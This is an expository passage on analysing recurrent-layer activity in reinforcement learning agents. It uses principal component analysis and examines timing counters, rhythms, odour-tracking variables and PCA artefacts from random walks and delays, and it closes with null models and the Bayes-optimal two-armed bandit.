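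Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared trained agents with untrained networks. They trained 50 LSTM agents to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer and another 50 to remember a stimulus during a delay, then classified the units using criteria from neuroscience. A "time cell" is a unit whose average activity carries more information about elapsed time than shuffled activity does, and a "ramping cell" is one whose average activity rises or falls almost linearly. The trained networks contained both kinds. In the untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell, but none as a ramping cell.

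Information about elapsed time is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to keep time, and a straight ramp is better evidence. This makes it somewhat more likely that training contributed to the counter Deverett and colleagues found. It does not show that the recurrent weights had to change, because the untrained networks also lacked the trained vision network that the frozen LSTM had.

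In the duration task, Lin and colleagues also found that a decoder fitted to correct trials recovered elapsed time just as accurately on incorrect trials. A similar comparison could help test whether the counter determines when the agent acts. If it does, its score should return to the starting value a few frames early on trials where the agent acts a few frames early. If the score returns on schedule, something else probably triggered the action.

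### A rhythm of four steps

Pednekar and colleagues trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video, with 20 frames per episode. The agent chooses "Interval" to mark a frame and "Go" to pass over it. It gains 1 point for each correct "Interval" and loses 1 for each wrong or missing one, so the score for a perfect episode is 5.

The agent's first component repeats every four steps. The separate shares of variance explained by the first two components add up to 84%, although the paper's text gives 86%. In agents with targets of two, three and five steps, the first component's period matched the target, and that component explained more than half of the variance in each agent.

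Much of this follows from the behaviour alone. The agent chooses its action from a weighted sum of the hidden state, so if it acts every fourth step, some of its activity must repeat every four steps, however it keeps time. The high explained variance is also less informative than it looks, because activity that repeats exactly every N steps has at most N - 1 principal components. With a target of two steps, one component would explain all the variance. With three steps, the first of two components would explain at least half. With four steps, the first two of three would explain at least two thirds, so 84% is not far above the minimum.

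Pednekar and colleagues contrast their agent's oscillations with the counter that Deverett and colleagues reported. Part of their evidence is a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. It shows a peak at 0.25 cycles per step in most units. But any sequence that repeats every four steps can be written as

s_t = A + B cos(πt/2) + C sin(πt/2) + D(-1)^t,

because four constants are enough to match any four values. The first term has frequency 0, the next two have frequency 1/4 and the last has frequency 1/2. No other frequencies are possible. A counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and then resets has the form

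s_t = 1.5 - cos(πt/2) - sin(πt/2) - 0.5(-1)^t.

Its variance is 1.25, of which 1 comes from frequency 1/4 and 0.25 from frequency 1/2. The same calculation for some other patterns gives these shares:

| Pattern | Values over four steps | Variance at frequency 1/4 | Variance at frequency 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth wave | 1, 0, -1, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Count up, then reset | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 80% | 20% |
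| Count up, then down | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Pulse on every fourth step | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 67% | 33% |

All four patterns have their largest peak at 1/4, so neither the peak nor the period can distinguish an oscillator from a counter. The balance between the two frequencies would help identify a counter that resets, but not one that counts up and then down, because the values 0, 1, 2, 1 are exactly 1 - cos(πt/2), a smooth wave. Longer targets make the shape easier to see. A counter that resets every 20 steps has only 61% of its variance at the main frequency, with the rest spread over nine higher ones.

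### Rhythms with and without outside events

Pednekar and colleagues also replaced the video with blank frames. The trained agent still earned the full 5 points, and its units kept the same frequencies. Since the agent receives only the current frame as input, nothing outside the network could have marked off the four steps. This rules out a counter that needs an outside event to reset it. The network could still contain a counter that resets itself, but under constant input such a counter is also an oscillator, because its activity repeats without outside help.

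*Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Labash, Stelzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an LSTM agent trained to collect food during 20 steps of daylight and stay at home during 20 steps of night. The agent can see whether it is day or night, but it has to leave the food at least four steps before dark to get home in time. The researchers point out that it could have solved this task with a simple counter that starts whenever the light changes. To check, they held the light constant after four days. The LSTM's average activity continued to rise and fall about every 40 steps, which would not happen if the agent relied on such a counter.

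Labash and colleagues also lengthened a single day or night by 10 steps. The next day, the agent left the food too early and took up to three days to readjust, whereas a counter that restarted at every dawn would have been correct again the next day. Before training, the LSTM did not oscillate under constant light. A rhythm appeared after about 55 training episodes, so in this agent the comparison with an untrained network does support attributing the rhythm to training.

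In another version of the four-step task, Pednekar and colleagues lengthened the episodes to 40 steps and inserted a red frame at a random point. The agent's actions affected its reward only after this frame appeared. The first component showed the four-step rhythm only after the red frame. Before it, the units oscillated more weakly and at other frequencies. The rhythm is therefore specific to the timing phase, but the behaviour again requires this, because the agent has no reason to act every fourth step until the red frame appears.

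In this version, the first two components explained only 37% and 24% of the variance. Between a third and about 60% of each episode comes before the red frame, and these steps add their own variance, so the lower shares need not mean that the rhythm was weaker.

The output weights provide the study's best evidence that the rhythm affects the agent's actions. Units with unusually large weights for "Interval" tend to oscillate with a large amplitude and to peak on the rewarded steps. The same reasoning can extend to principal components. Let w be the list of weights for "Interval" minus the weights for "Go". At step t, component j then changes the agent's preference for "Interval" by

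(wᵀv_j) × s_j(t).

If w is perpendicular to the first component's loadings, that component has no direct effect on the action, however much variance it explains. The calculation leaves out indirect effects, since activity at one step influences activity at later steps.

### Unexplained oscillations in a cooking game

Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) made timing part of a larger task in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*. Their agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup to cook and then carries it to a counter. Cooking takes 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps, depending on the version, and the agent gets no signal when the soup is ready. In a dual-task version, the agent must also judge, during the first four steps of cooking, whether numbers are below 5.

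At all four cooking times, the dual-task agents waited longer before first trying the oven, much as people produce longer intervals when they are busy with something else. However, the researchers trained only one agent for each combination of task and cooking time, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

PCA of the 256 hidden-state units showed complicated oscillations that had several peaks per cycle and restarted after each delivery. For cooking times of 7 and 10 steps, the first component of the single-task agents had some peaks at the frequency of the cooking time or higher, while that of the dual-task agents had peaks at lower frequencies. The researchers could not link these peaks to a timer and did not explain the components.

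The agent's route through the kitchen could produce such oscillations without any timer. Each soup requires the same sequence of movements, so the activity should roughly repeat once per soup. If a full cycle takes 14 steps, the Fourier transform can have peaks at 1/14, 2/14, 3/14 and so on. The second peak, at 1/7, matches the frequency of a seven-step timer. If an agent took longer over each soup, all the peaks would shift to lower frequencies. With a cooking time of 10 steps, the dual-task agent made about 53% as many soups as the single-task agent, so its cycles were much longer.

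Moving the delivery counter farther away without changing the cooking time would test this explanation. Peaks that come from the route would move to lower frequencies, while a peak from a cooking timer should stay where it was. The task does not require a timer, since an agent without an LSTM solved the single-task version by trying the oven repeatedly until the soup came out.

### Comparing the two timing results

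The counter and the four-step rhythm come from agents that differ in several ways at once.

| | Reproducing a delay | Acting on every fourth frame |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | New on each trial, 10 to 100 frames | Always four steps |
| Outside events | Ready and Set cues | None, or one red frame |
| Recorded activity | Cell state, 128 units | Hidden state, 256 units |
| What the LSTM feeds | Policy and value networks | Action network only |
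| First component | Rises, then falls | Repeats every four steps |
| Explained variance | Not reported | 56% |

The tasks alone could explain much of the contrast. If an agent reproduced the same delay repeatedly without a pause, a score that counted up and down would trace a triangular wave, with about 99% of its variance at a single frequency, and would look like an oscillation on a plot. The component in the work of Deverett and colleagues can be identified as a counter because its turning point moves with the Set cue, which would not be visible if the delay were fixed.

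The choice of state probably matters less, at least for the rhythm. The tanh in the hidden state can flatten a steady rise but cannot make it repeat. The output gate could do so by opening on every fourth step, but it would then need an input that repeats every four steps.

The difference in what the LSTM feeds may matter more. Lin and colleagues trained some agents with separate recurrent layers for policy and value on the task that required remembering a stimulus. In the agents that learned it, many value-layer units ramped during the delay, whereas policy-layer units oscillated and almost none ramped. Pednekar and colleagues examined only the action network, while the LSTM in the interval-reproduction agent feeds both policy and value.

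An accurate value estimate depends on the time left until a reward. Deverett and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 at 20 steps away and 0.45 at 80 steps away. The counter's score after the Set cue is close to the quantity needed for this calculation. The counter might therefore contribute to the value estimate, which affects learning but not the trained agent's choices, while the policy might depend on other activity for the timing of actions. Many of the agents with separate layers failed to learn, and their task did not require timing, so this is only a plausible explanation.

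Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, observe that findings about timing mechanisms vary considerably with the task and reward structure, and that the field has lacked a common benchmark. They offer a set of cooking tasks as one. LSTM agents with enough units succeeded at the tasks, but the researchers found no quantitative evidence that the agents timed intervals as people do. The resemblance that Deverett and colleagues noted between their counter and recordings from monkey parietal cortex is therefore weak evidence that the two keep time in the same way.

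### Variables in the odour-tracking agents

The agents that Singh and colleagues trained have a plain recurrent layer, which updates its 64 units by

h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t-1) + W_x x_t + b).

The agent's recurrent network has no gates or cell state, so there is only one state to record. The input x_t contains three numbers: two for the wind velocity relative to the agent's body and one for the odour concentration. The agent must use these to find the odour's source by choosing how sharply to turn and how fast to move. Inside the plume, it flies mostly upwind. When it loses the odour, it makes wide movements, usually across the wind, and after a second or more it begins to spiral or weave.

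Five to eight principal components explain 90% of the variance in the recurrent layer's activity. Singh and colleagues identify four variables in this layer: the agent's head direction relative to the ground, the time since it last smelled the odour, and fading averages of recent odour concentration and of recent encounters with the odour.

The researchers plotted the activity in the space of the leading components and coloured each point by head direction or by time since the last odour. The colours form visible gradients, but the plots do not measure how well the components predict either variable. For the two averages, the researchers fitted a linear regression between the averages and the activity. The fit was good for concentration, with an R² (the share of variance that the regression explains) of 0.86 to 0.92 across the five agents, and weaker for encounters, at 0.51 to 0.71.

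Singh and colleagues chose the averaging lengths that gave the best fit, 6 to 12 steps for concentration and 40 to 62 steps for encounters. This choice and the slow change of both signals tend to raise R², so a comparison with swapped episodes would be useful. A comparison with an untrained network would also be useful, because any recurrent layer that receives the odour concentration and lets old activity fade will contain something like a fading average, whether or not it has learned to track plumes.

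Encoding head direction may also require less memory than it seems to. The agent's current input includes the wind's direction relative to its body, which largely indicates which way the agent is facing when the wind is constant. Only episodes in which the wind changes direction can separate head direction from sensed wind. Singh and colleagues pooled both kinds of episode, but a separate plot of the changing-wind episodes would show whether the layer tracks direction relative to the ground.

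The relationship between behaviour and the components is also partly circular. The researchers divide behaviour into three modes (tracking, recovering and lost) and find that the activity in tracking and lost forms distinct though overlapping regions. But they define the modes mainly by the time since the agent last smelled the odour, with the lost mode beginning after 25 to 38 steps, depending on the agent. If the activity carries information about this time, it will differ between the modes almost automatically.

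### What the action classifier shows

To find out how important the four variables are, Singh and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the agent's actions from those variables and the three current sensory inputs. They sorted actions into six classes by combining left, centre or right turns with fast or slow movement, and they tested the classifier on episodes not used for training.

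| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the most common action) | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Current sensory inputs | 0.49 to 0.74 |
| Current inputs and the four variables | 0.67 to 0.84 |

Adding the variables raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points in every agent. The researchers then shuffled one input at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Time since the last odour was always one of the two most important inputs, and both averages mattered far more than the current odour concentration.

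This is good evidence that the agents' actions depend on the past. In agreement with it, Singh and colleagues found that when the wind changed direction, feedforward agents did better with a longer history of inputs, and recurrent agents did better still. But they gave the classifier no activity from the recurrent layer. They calculated all four variables from the course of each episode, so the test concerns the relation between events and actions, and would give the same result whatever form the memory took inside the network.

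Suppose an agent stores only a fading average of odour that keeps 80% of its value at each step. If the average is 1 when the odour disappears, it falls to 0.33 after 5 steps and to 0.11 after 10, so each value corresponds to a particular time since the last odour. A decision tree uses only the order of the values, so it can split on time just as well as on the average. Time since the last odour could then rank as highly important even though the agent never represents it separately. In practice, the average would start from a different level each time, which would make the two variables less interchangeable. Singh and colleagues caution that correlations between the inputs make the importance estimates approximate, and that other variables might explain the agents' decisions better.

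A more direct test would have the classifier predict actions from the scores of the leading components. The policy network receives only the hidden state, so a flexible classifier given all 64 units and enough data should predict actions at least as well as one given the seven inputs. If five to eight components did nearly as well as all 64 units, the leading components would contain most of the information relevant to action. It would still be uncertain whether the policy network gets that information from those components, because the discarded components could also carry it.

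### Loops and the search for fixed points

Singh and colleagues also looked for fixed points, states that the network would stay in if its input did not change. Researchers often describe trained recurrent networks in terms of such points, because activity that settles at one of them can store a memory. A fixed point h* for a constant input x satisfies

h* = tanh(W_h h* + W_x x + b).

The researchers found no fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, in any of their agents. However, each agent must have at least one by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the update is a continuous function that maps any state with values between -1 and 1 to a state in the same range. The search may have missed these fixed points, or they may lie too far from the activity during flight to help explain it.

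The weights nevertheless show that the network can retain information for some time. Near a given state, a small disturbance along an eigenvector of the linearised update shrinks by a factor |λ| at each step, so it falls to about 37% of its size after

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps. With |λ| = 0.92, τ is 12 steps, or about half a second. Most directions in the trained networks had values of τ below this, but the longest in each agent ranged from 57 to 117 steps. Before training, some exceeded the full 300 steps of an episode, so training had shortened the longest memories to fit the task.

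Singh and colleagues describe two shapes in plots of the leading components, rather than fixed points. Activity during tracking forms a funnel, and activity in the lost mode forms a loop that resembles a limit cycle, a closed path to which a system keeps returning. They saw these shapes in four of the five agents. Some of the plots use components calculated from a single episode, so their axes differ from one plot to the next. PCA can also produce oscillating components from smooth random activity, so a loop should be compared with suitable artificial data.

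In an earlier version of their work, Singh and colleagues measured how quickly the activity moves between the two regions. The activity reached the tracking region fairly quickly after the agent entered the plume, but took significantly longer to reach the lost region after the agent left the plume, again in four of the five agents. A clock that resets at each contact with the odour would behave this way, but so would a fading average that jumps up at each contact and then slowly declines.

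When a lost agent flies in a spiral, the wind direction relative to its body keeps rotating, so the recurrent layer receives a periodic input. As with the four-step rhythm, it is unclear whether the layer generates the loop, and thereby steers the agent in circles, or the loop simply follows the changing wind signal. A version of the constant-light test could distinguish the two by holding the wind and odour inputs fixed once the agent has begun to spiral, while the recurrent layer keeps running. If the loop continues, the network can sustain it alone, and if it dies away, it depends on the agent's movement through the wind.

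## Theory and simulation of misleading components

Activity that changes gradually can produce loops and waves in a component plot even when nothing in the network is periodic. Mathematical theory predicts the shapes of these patterns and how much variance they explain. Analysts can use these predictions to tell which features of a plot still need an explanation.

### The spectrum of a random walk

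Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the components of a random walk in a space with very many dimensions. They wanted to understand plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics is the same for a recording of activity. At each step, the walk makes a random move unrelated to its earlier moves:

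x_t = x_(t-1) + ξ_t.

Let the record have n steps, scaled so that the squared length of a move averages 1.

The derivation compares time steps instead of units. If v is a component, then XᵀXv = λv, and multiplying both sides by X gives

XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv).

The scores Xv are therefore an eigenvector of XXᵀ, the table of dot products between the activity at every pair of time steps. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, two random moves are almost perpendicular and their dot product is close to zero. The dot product of the walk's positions at steps s and t is then the number of moves they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. This table is the same for every such walk, so the scores are also the same, apart from their signs.

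After centring, the inverse of the table turns a sequence u into 2u_t - u_(t-1) - u_(t+1), with small changes at the two ends. If u is a cosine that completes k half-periods over the record, u_t = cos(πkt/n), this operation changes only its size:

2u_t - u_(t-1) - u_(t+1) = 2(1 - cos(πk/n)) u_t.

The scores are therefore cosines, and the eigenvalues are

λ_k = 1 / (2(1 - cos(πk/n))) ≈ n² / (π²k²).

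Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, component k explains a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²).

Under the formula for a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Six components explain 90%, and the participation ratio is 2.5, even though the walk may move equally in thousands of dimensions. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions agreed closely with the formula.

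If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of a walk without drift. In a record of 1,000 steps, a drift per step of only about 4.5% of the typical step size accounts for half of the total variance. Activity that is random apart from a steady drift can therefore produce a first component that rises steadily and explains most of the variance.

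### Why the plots look designed

Each score combines many independent moves, so the randomness averages out and leaves a smooth line. Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve, the kind of figure traced by two vibrations at right angles. For the first two components, the identity cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) - 1 makes the curve a parabola.

| Components plotted | Shape for a random walk |
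|---|---|
| First and second | Parabola that turns halfway through the record |
| First and third | S-shaped curve with two turning points |
| Second and third | Curve that crosses itself once and encloses a loop |

Unrelated random walks all produce these shapes, so even finding the same one in several agents is not evidence that the parabola shows a network moving towards one state and then changing course, or that the loop shows a cycle.

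The loadings differ from walk to walk, so a split-half check between two single episodes is informative. If the episodes are independent random walks in many dimensions, the components of one explain almost none of the variance in the other. A large share of explained variance therefore means that the two episodes vary along the same directions.

A parabola doesn't show that a process is random, either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, during training. Plots of the weights' leading components looked almost identical to those of random walks, except that the first component had extra variance. Yet the network learned to classify 71% of the validation images correctly.

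### Activity that returns towards its average

Recurrent activity usually fades unless new input renews it, so a better model is often a walk that loses a fraction α of its value at each step:

x_t = (1 - α)x_(t-1) + ξ_t.

The eigenvalues become approximately

λ_k ≈ 1 / (α² + (1 - α)π²k²/n²).

(The formula that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print has 2πk/n in place of πk/n, which does not match their random-walk result when α is 0.) When α² is the smaller term, the process still looks like a random walk. When α² is larger, the leading components have almost equal variance. The formula gives these shares for a record of 1,000 steps in a space with enough dimensions:

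| Fraction lost per step (α) | Approximate memory in steps (1/α) | First component | First three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 61% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 59% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2% | 6% |

How closely the activity resembles a random walk depends on the length of the recording relative to the activity's memory. An LSTM cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 has a memory of about 100 steps, so its activity looks much more like a random walk in an episode of 50 steps than in one of 5,000.

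The units in a layer usually retain their values for different lengths of time, and the slow units account for most of the variance. Suppose that 5 cell-state units in a layer of 128 keep 99.9% of their value at each step, while the other 123 keep 90%. All of them receive independent random input of equal variance. In a very long recording, each slow unit has about 500 times the variance of its input, and each fast unit has about 5 times. The 5 slow units then account for 79% of the total variance, although their activity is unrelated.

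*A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports a similar pattern in brain recordings. Components with more variance changed more slowly in all of its recordings, as its model predicted. An analyst should therefore expect a leading component to change slowly, whatever the task.

### When the theory applies

The derivation requires moves with zero mean and finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian or equally large in every direction. It also requires many more independent directions than time steps. Few recordings of agents meet this condition, because a recording of a layer with 128 or 256 units may span thousands of steps.

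The leading components can match the predicted cosines under a weaker condition than this one. For a random walk in 128 equally active, independent units, a rough calculation gives a first component that contains the second cosine at about 6% of the component's amplitude, and a fifth component that contains the sixth cosine at about 24%. The first few scores should therefore be close to the predicted cosines, while later ones become irregular. Units that move together reduce the number of independent directions and make the match worse.

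Economists have found the same problem with modest numbers of variables. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 50 independent random walks together with 50 series of pure noise, each 100 observations long. The first three components seem to explain 38% of the variance, although no two series are related. If the walks and the noise contribute equal variance, the random-walk formula predicts about 41%. Gonzalo and Pitarakis warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (2020) that false relationships can appear even among series that return slowly to their average.

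The theory also assumes a single continuous record. Stacking many episodes changes the prediction, because independent walks head in different directions. With enough episodes of equally active, independent units, the covariance becomes the same in every direction, and each of 128 components explains about 0.8% of the variance. Results from a single episode, or from an average over episodes, are therefore much more vulnerable to misleading components than results from a large pooled recording.

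### Smooth and shifted signals

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that the problem extends well beyond random walks. PCA also produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or from copies of a brief signal shifted in time, even if none of the signals oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that these components characteristically each have their own frequency, and that those with lower frequencies explain more variance.

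Smoothness has this effect because activity at nearby time steps is similar. Suppose the covariance between two steps depends only on how far apart they are. Multiplying a sequence by the covariance matrix then replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours, with the same weights at every step. Except near the ends of the record, this turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so waves are the eigenvectors. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid, where the eigenvalues are related to the Fourier transform of the data.

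The leading components can be sinusoidal even when the original signal is not smooth. In a simulation, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random levels, held each for five points, and made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of the sequence. The leading components of these copies were sines and cosines. Dyer and Kording point out that different datasets can have similar components because they share the same low-frequency profile, which makes it hard to infer the source of the data from the components.

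### Components shaped like derivatives

Small delays between units produce particularly misleading components. Kobak and colleagues noticed that two of the decision components in their vibration task resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and briefly argued for treating such components as artefacts.

Suppose that every unit follows the same bump of activity z(t), with its own strength a_i and its own small time shift τ_i. The activity of unit i is then

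y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bump. Writing b_i = a_i τ_i, the activity of the whole layer is approximately

y(t) ≈ a z(t) + b z′(t).

One signal now occupies two directions, a and b. If these are perpendicular, the covariance matrix is approximately

C ≈ aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨z′²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over time. The first component follows the bump. The second follows its slope, so it is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. Keeping the next term of the expansion adds a third component shaped like the curvature.

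For a Gaussian bump of width w and shifts with standard deviation s, the second component has about s²/(2w²) times the variance of the first. With a width of 10 steps and shifts of 3 steps, this is 4.5%. Larger shifts require an exact calculation. For Gaussian shifts with standard deviation w, the first three components explain about 73%, 20% and 5% of the variance over a long window, before centring.

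Many of the shifts in the recordings that Kobak and colleagues analysed arose because the neurons were recorded in different sessions. An agent's units are recorded together, so a bump that comes early in one episode and late in another stays on the same direction a and adds no component. The units can still respond at different delays within an episode, because a signal takes several steps to spread through a recurrent layer. These delays are real and can produce a second component, but they are not a second variable. An analyst who saw that component rise before a reward and fall after it might wrongly conclude that the agent separately represents anticipation.

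The loadings help to detect this. Since b_i/a_i = τ_i, the ratio of each unit's loading on the second component to its loading on the first should be proportional to its time shift. If these ratios correlate with the units' peak times, delays are probably the explanation.

Delays can also look like rotation. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 neurons whose firing depended on the velocity of a reach, with delays that varied by about 72 milliseconds. The later components formed a series of waves that no single neuron showed, and plotting components against one another gave horseshoe shapes. A method designed to find rotations found them at about the strength seen in monkey motor cortex, although the simulation included no rotational dynamics. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous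 motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) describes a similar problem in brain recordings, where small timing offsets appeared as wave-like third and fourth components when the data were averaged before PCA.

### What this means for agents

High explained variance in a few components is weak evidence for a simple mechanism. Singh and colleagues needed five to eight components to explain 90% of the variance in their odour-tracking agents' activity, and a random walk needs six. In the foraging agent that Wispinski and colleagues analysed, the second component explained 14% of the variance, compared with 15% for a random walk. The matches are probably coincidences, because both recordings pooled many episodes, but these percentages alone don't distinguish the agents' activity from a random walk.

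In a pooled recording, a concentrated spectrum suggests that activity varies along the same directions in many episodes, but the cause could be a few slow units or an input that all the units share.

The period of a component is more informative. In a random walk of n steps, component k has a period of 2n/k steps, so the period doubles when the window doubles in length. A component whose period is close to the length of the window, or twice that length, is therefore suspect. A period that still matches the task when the window changes needs another explanation, as with the four-step rhythm that Pednekar and colleagues found. In a 20-step random walk, a four-step wave would be the tenth component and would explain less than 1% of the variance, compared with the 56% they observed.

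Counting how many times the activity goes round can help tell whether the loops in the odour-tracking agents are true cycles. A random walk crosses its own path only a few times in its leading components, and no two of its components have the same frequency. A true cycle can repeat many times in a single plane, with two components at the same frequency a quarter of a period apart. Smoothness alone could easily explain one circuit in an episode, especially when the components come from that episode, but ten similar circuits in the first two components would be hard to explain that way.

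Looking at single units also helps, because an oscillation that PCA creates may not appear in any of them. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes LSTMs in which every hidden-state unit flipped between two values at each step, which happened in at most 4 of 28 trained networks of any given size. PCA did not create this oscillation, but the study treated it as pathological behaviour rather than a task variable.

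### Turning points that independent evidence supports

A turning point in a component plot can still mark a real change. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that learn to predict numbers from examples in their input. Each example sequence follows one of M fixed rules. The trained network memorises the rules when M is small, but learns ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules, when M is large. For intermediate M, it approaches the general method before switching to memorising.

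Carroll and colleagues recorded the networks' predictions at 2,203 points during training and ran one PCA on all the networks together. The first component followed the general progress of training. For networks with intermediate M, the second component reached a turning point near the general solution. Random walks also produce turning points, so the researchers relied on separate evidence and accepted this one only because it coincided with the minimum in the network's error on new rules. That minimum came after about 2,600 training steps for M = 16 and about 14,700 for M = 128, so the turning points were at different positions in the 150,000-step record.

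A random walk that takes large steps early and small ones later has an early turning point, so a turning point away from the middle of the record does not by itself rule out a random walk. Training often slows down in this way, and an agent's activity may too after it settles into an episode. The curves also depend on the choice of rows. Carroll and colleagues obtained fairly different ones when they spaced the training checkpoints evenly instead of concentrating them near the start.

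For an agent, the independent evidence could be a change in behaviour, such as abandoning a search. When the same components are used for every episode, the turning point should coincide with that change whether it comes early or late in the episode.

### Null models for recurrent layers

Several comparisons can test whether a component needs a more interesting explanation than smoothness or delays.

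| Null model | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial units with matched autocorrelation | Smoothness within each unit | Input shared by many units |
| Shorter and longer windows | Waves created by the length of the record | Delays between units, periodic behaviour |
| Conditions reassigned separately for each unit | One response profile at different delays | Shared input that differs between conditions |
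| Untrained network with the same observations | Patterns in the input and general effects of recurrence | Whether the agent uses the component |

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with itself at later steps. To imitate it in the simplest way, the analyst measures the correlation r between a unit's activity at neighbouring steps and generates an artificial unit by

y_t = r y_(t-1) + √(1 - r²) ε_t,

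where ε_t is fresh random noise with variance 1, and then rescales y to the variance of the real unit. After doing this independently for every unit, the analyst applies the same alignment, averaging and PCA as in the original analysis. Repeating the procedure 1,000 times gives a range for the explained variance and for the strength of any rhythm. For positive r, these artificial units have no preferred period above the slowest fluctuations, so a rhythm that stands out from the range needs another cause.

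The frequency-preserving null model that Shin and colleagues prefer can test whether units are coordinated, but it cannot test whether a rhythm exists, because a real rhythm survives in every artificial unit. Both methods need care with counters and other steady trends, which a stationary model reproduces poorly.

PCA on the change in activity from one step to the next usefully complements PCA on the activity itself. For independent random walks, these changes are unrelated, so the concentrated spectrum disappears. However, taking differences also magnifies fast activity and can hide a slow variable that the agent tracks. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* takes a related approach, removing the persistent part of each variable before PCA. In its simulations, a test based on this approach correctly found no common factors when there were at least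 600 observations.

Changing the window requires no new data. Suppose the first three components of a 200-step recording have periods of 400, 200 and 133 steps. If they come from a random walk, cutting the recording to 100 steps should give periods of 200, 100 and 67. A 25-step rhythm from the task should keep its period. Derivative-shaped components should also keep their shape, because it depends on the width of the bump and the delays, which do not change with the window.

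Michaels and colleagues developed a permutation test that is useful when a pattern involves several task conditions, such as different distances between patches. The test reassigns the recordings among conditions separately for each unit, and keeps only reassignments that leave the covariance between units at least 95% similar to the original. In their velocity-tuned simulation, the rotations remained after reassignment (p = 0.71), so they did not depend on how conditions were matched across units. In a simulation built from true oscillators, reassignment eliminated the rotations (p < 0.001). Rotations in monkey motor cortex and in a trained recurrent network also depended on the original assignment, so variable delays are a poor explanation for them.

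To compare the trained network with an untrained one, the researcher records every input to the trained agent's recurrent layer during its episodes, including previous rewards and actions, and feeds these inputs to a recurrent layer with random weights. If the trained agent turns in circles, its observations repeat, and the random layer's activity will probably oscillate too. If the untrained agent chose its own actions, it would receive different observations, and the comparison would no longer control for the input.

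The untrained network's random weights should come from the distribution used to start training. In *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing*, a random network with strongly unbalanced weights flipped between two states at every step, and this oscillation appeared in all eight leading components. With balanced weights, the same components were chaotic. A poorly chosen untrained network could therefore make a result look more or less unusual than it is.

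A network can learn even when the variance explained by its principal components barely changes. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) examines networks that learn to add up their input over time. When the initial weights are very small, activity lies almost entirely along one direction both before and after learning. At first this is the direction in which the input enters, and learning replaces it with the direction the network uses to integrate. The analyst therefore has to compare the components' directions and time courses as well as their explained variance.

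Following the components throughout training can reveal more than comparing only the start and the end. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), networks learned to imitate systems that switch randomly between hidden states. Their activity at first settled at a single point, then passed through an unstable phase and finally formed closed orbits. A separate analysis of how random input drives the recurrent dynamics showed that the effect sustaining the orbits emerged after the same transition. Because this result agrees with the plots, PCA is unlikely to have created the orbits.

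## Tests where the right answer is known

Null models can rule out a trivial cause for a component but cannot establish which variable it tracks. For some simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal agent must remember and compare a trained agent's memory with it. They can also train a network to compute variables they have chosen and check whether PCA finds them.

### What a two-armed bandit requires

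In a two-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms. In the simplest version, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent doesn't know each arm's probability of giving a 1, which stays the same for an episode of 20 pulls. It has to find out which arm is better while collecting as much reward as it can.

The Bayes-optimal agent does this as well as possible. It starts from a prior, here that every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each pull. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the probability that the next pull of that arm wins is

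(w + 1) / (w + l + 2).

An arm with three wins and one loss therefore has an expected payout of 4/6, or 0.67, and an untried arm has an expected payout of 0.5.

An agent needs more than each arm's expected payout to choose well. Suppose two pulls remain, arm A has one win and one loss, and arm B is untried, so both have an expected payout of 0.5. If the agent pulls A, a win raises A's expected payout to 0.6, and after a loss the agent can switch to B at 0.5, so the last pull is worth 0.55 on average. If the agent pulls B instead, a win raises B's expected payout to 0.67, and after a loss the agent can switch to A at 0.5, so the last pull is worth 0.58 on average. B is the better choice because the agent knows less about it.

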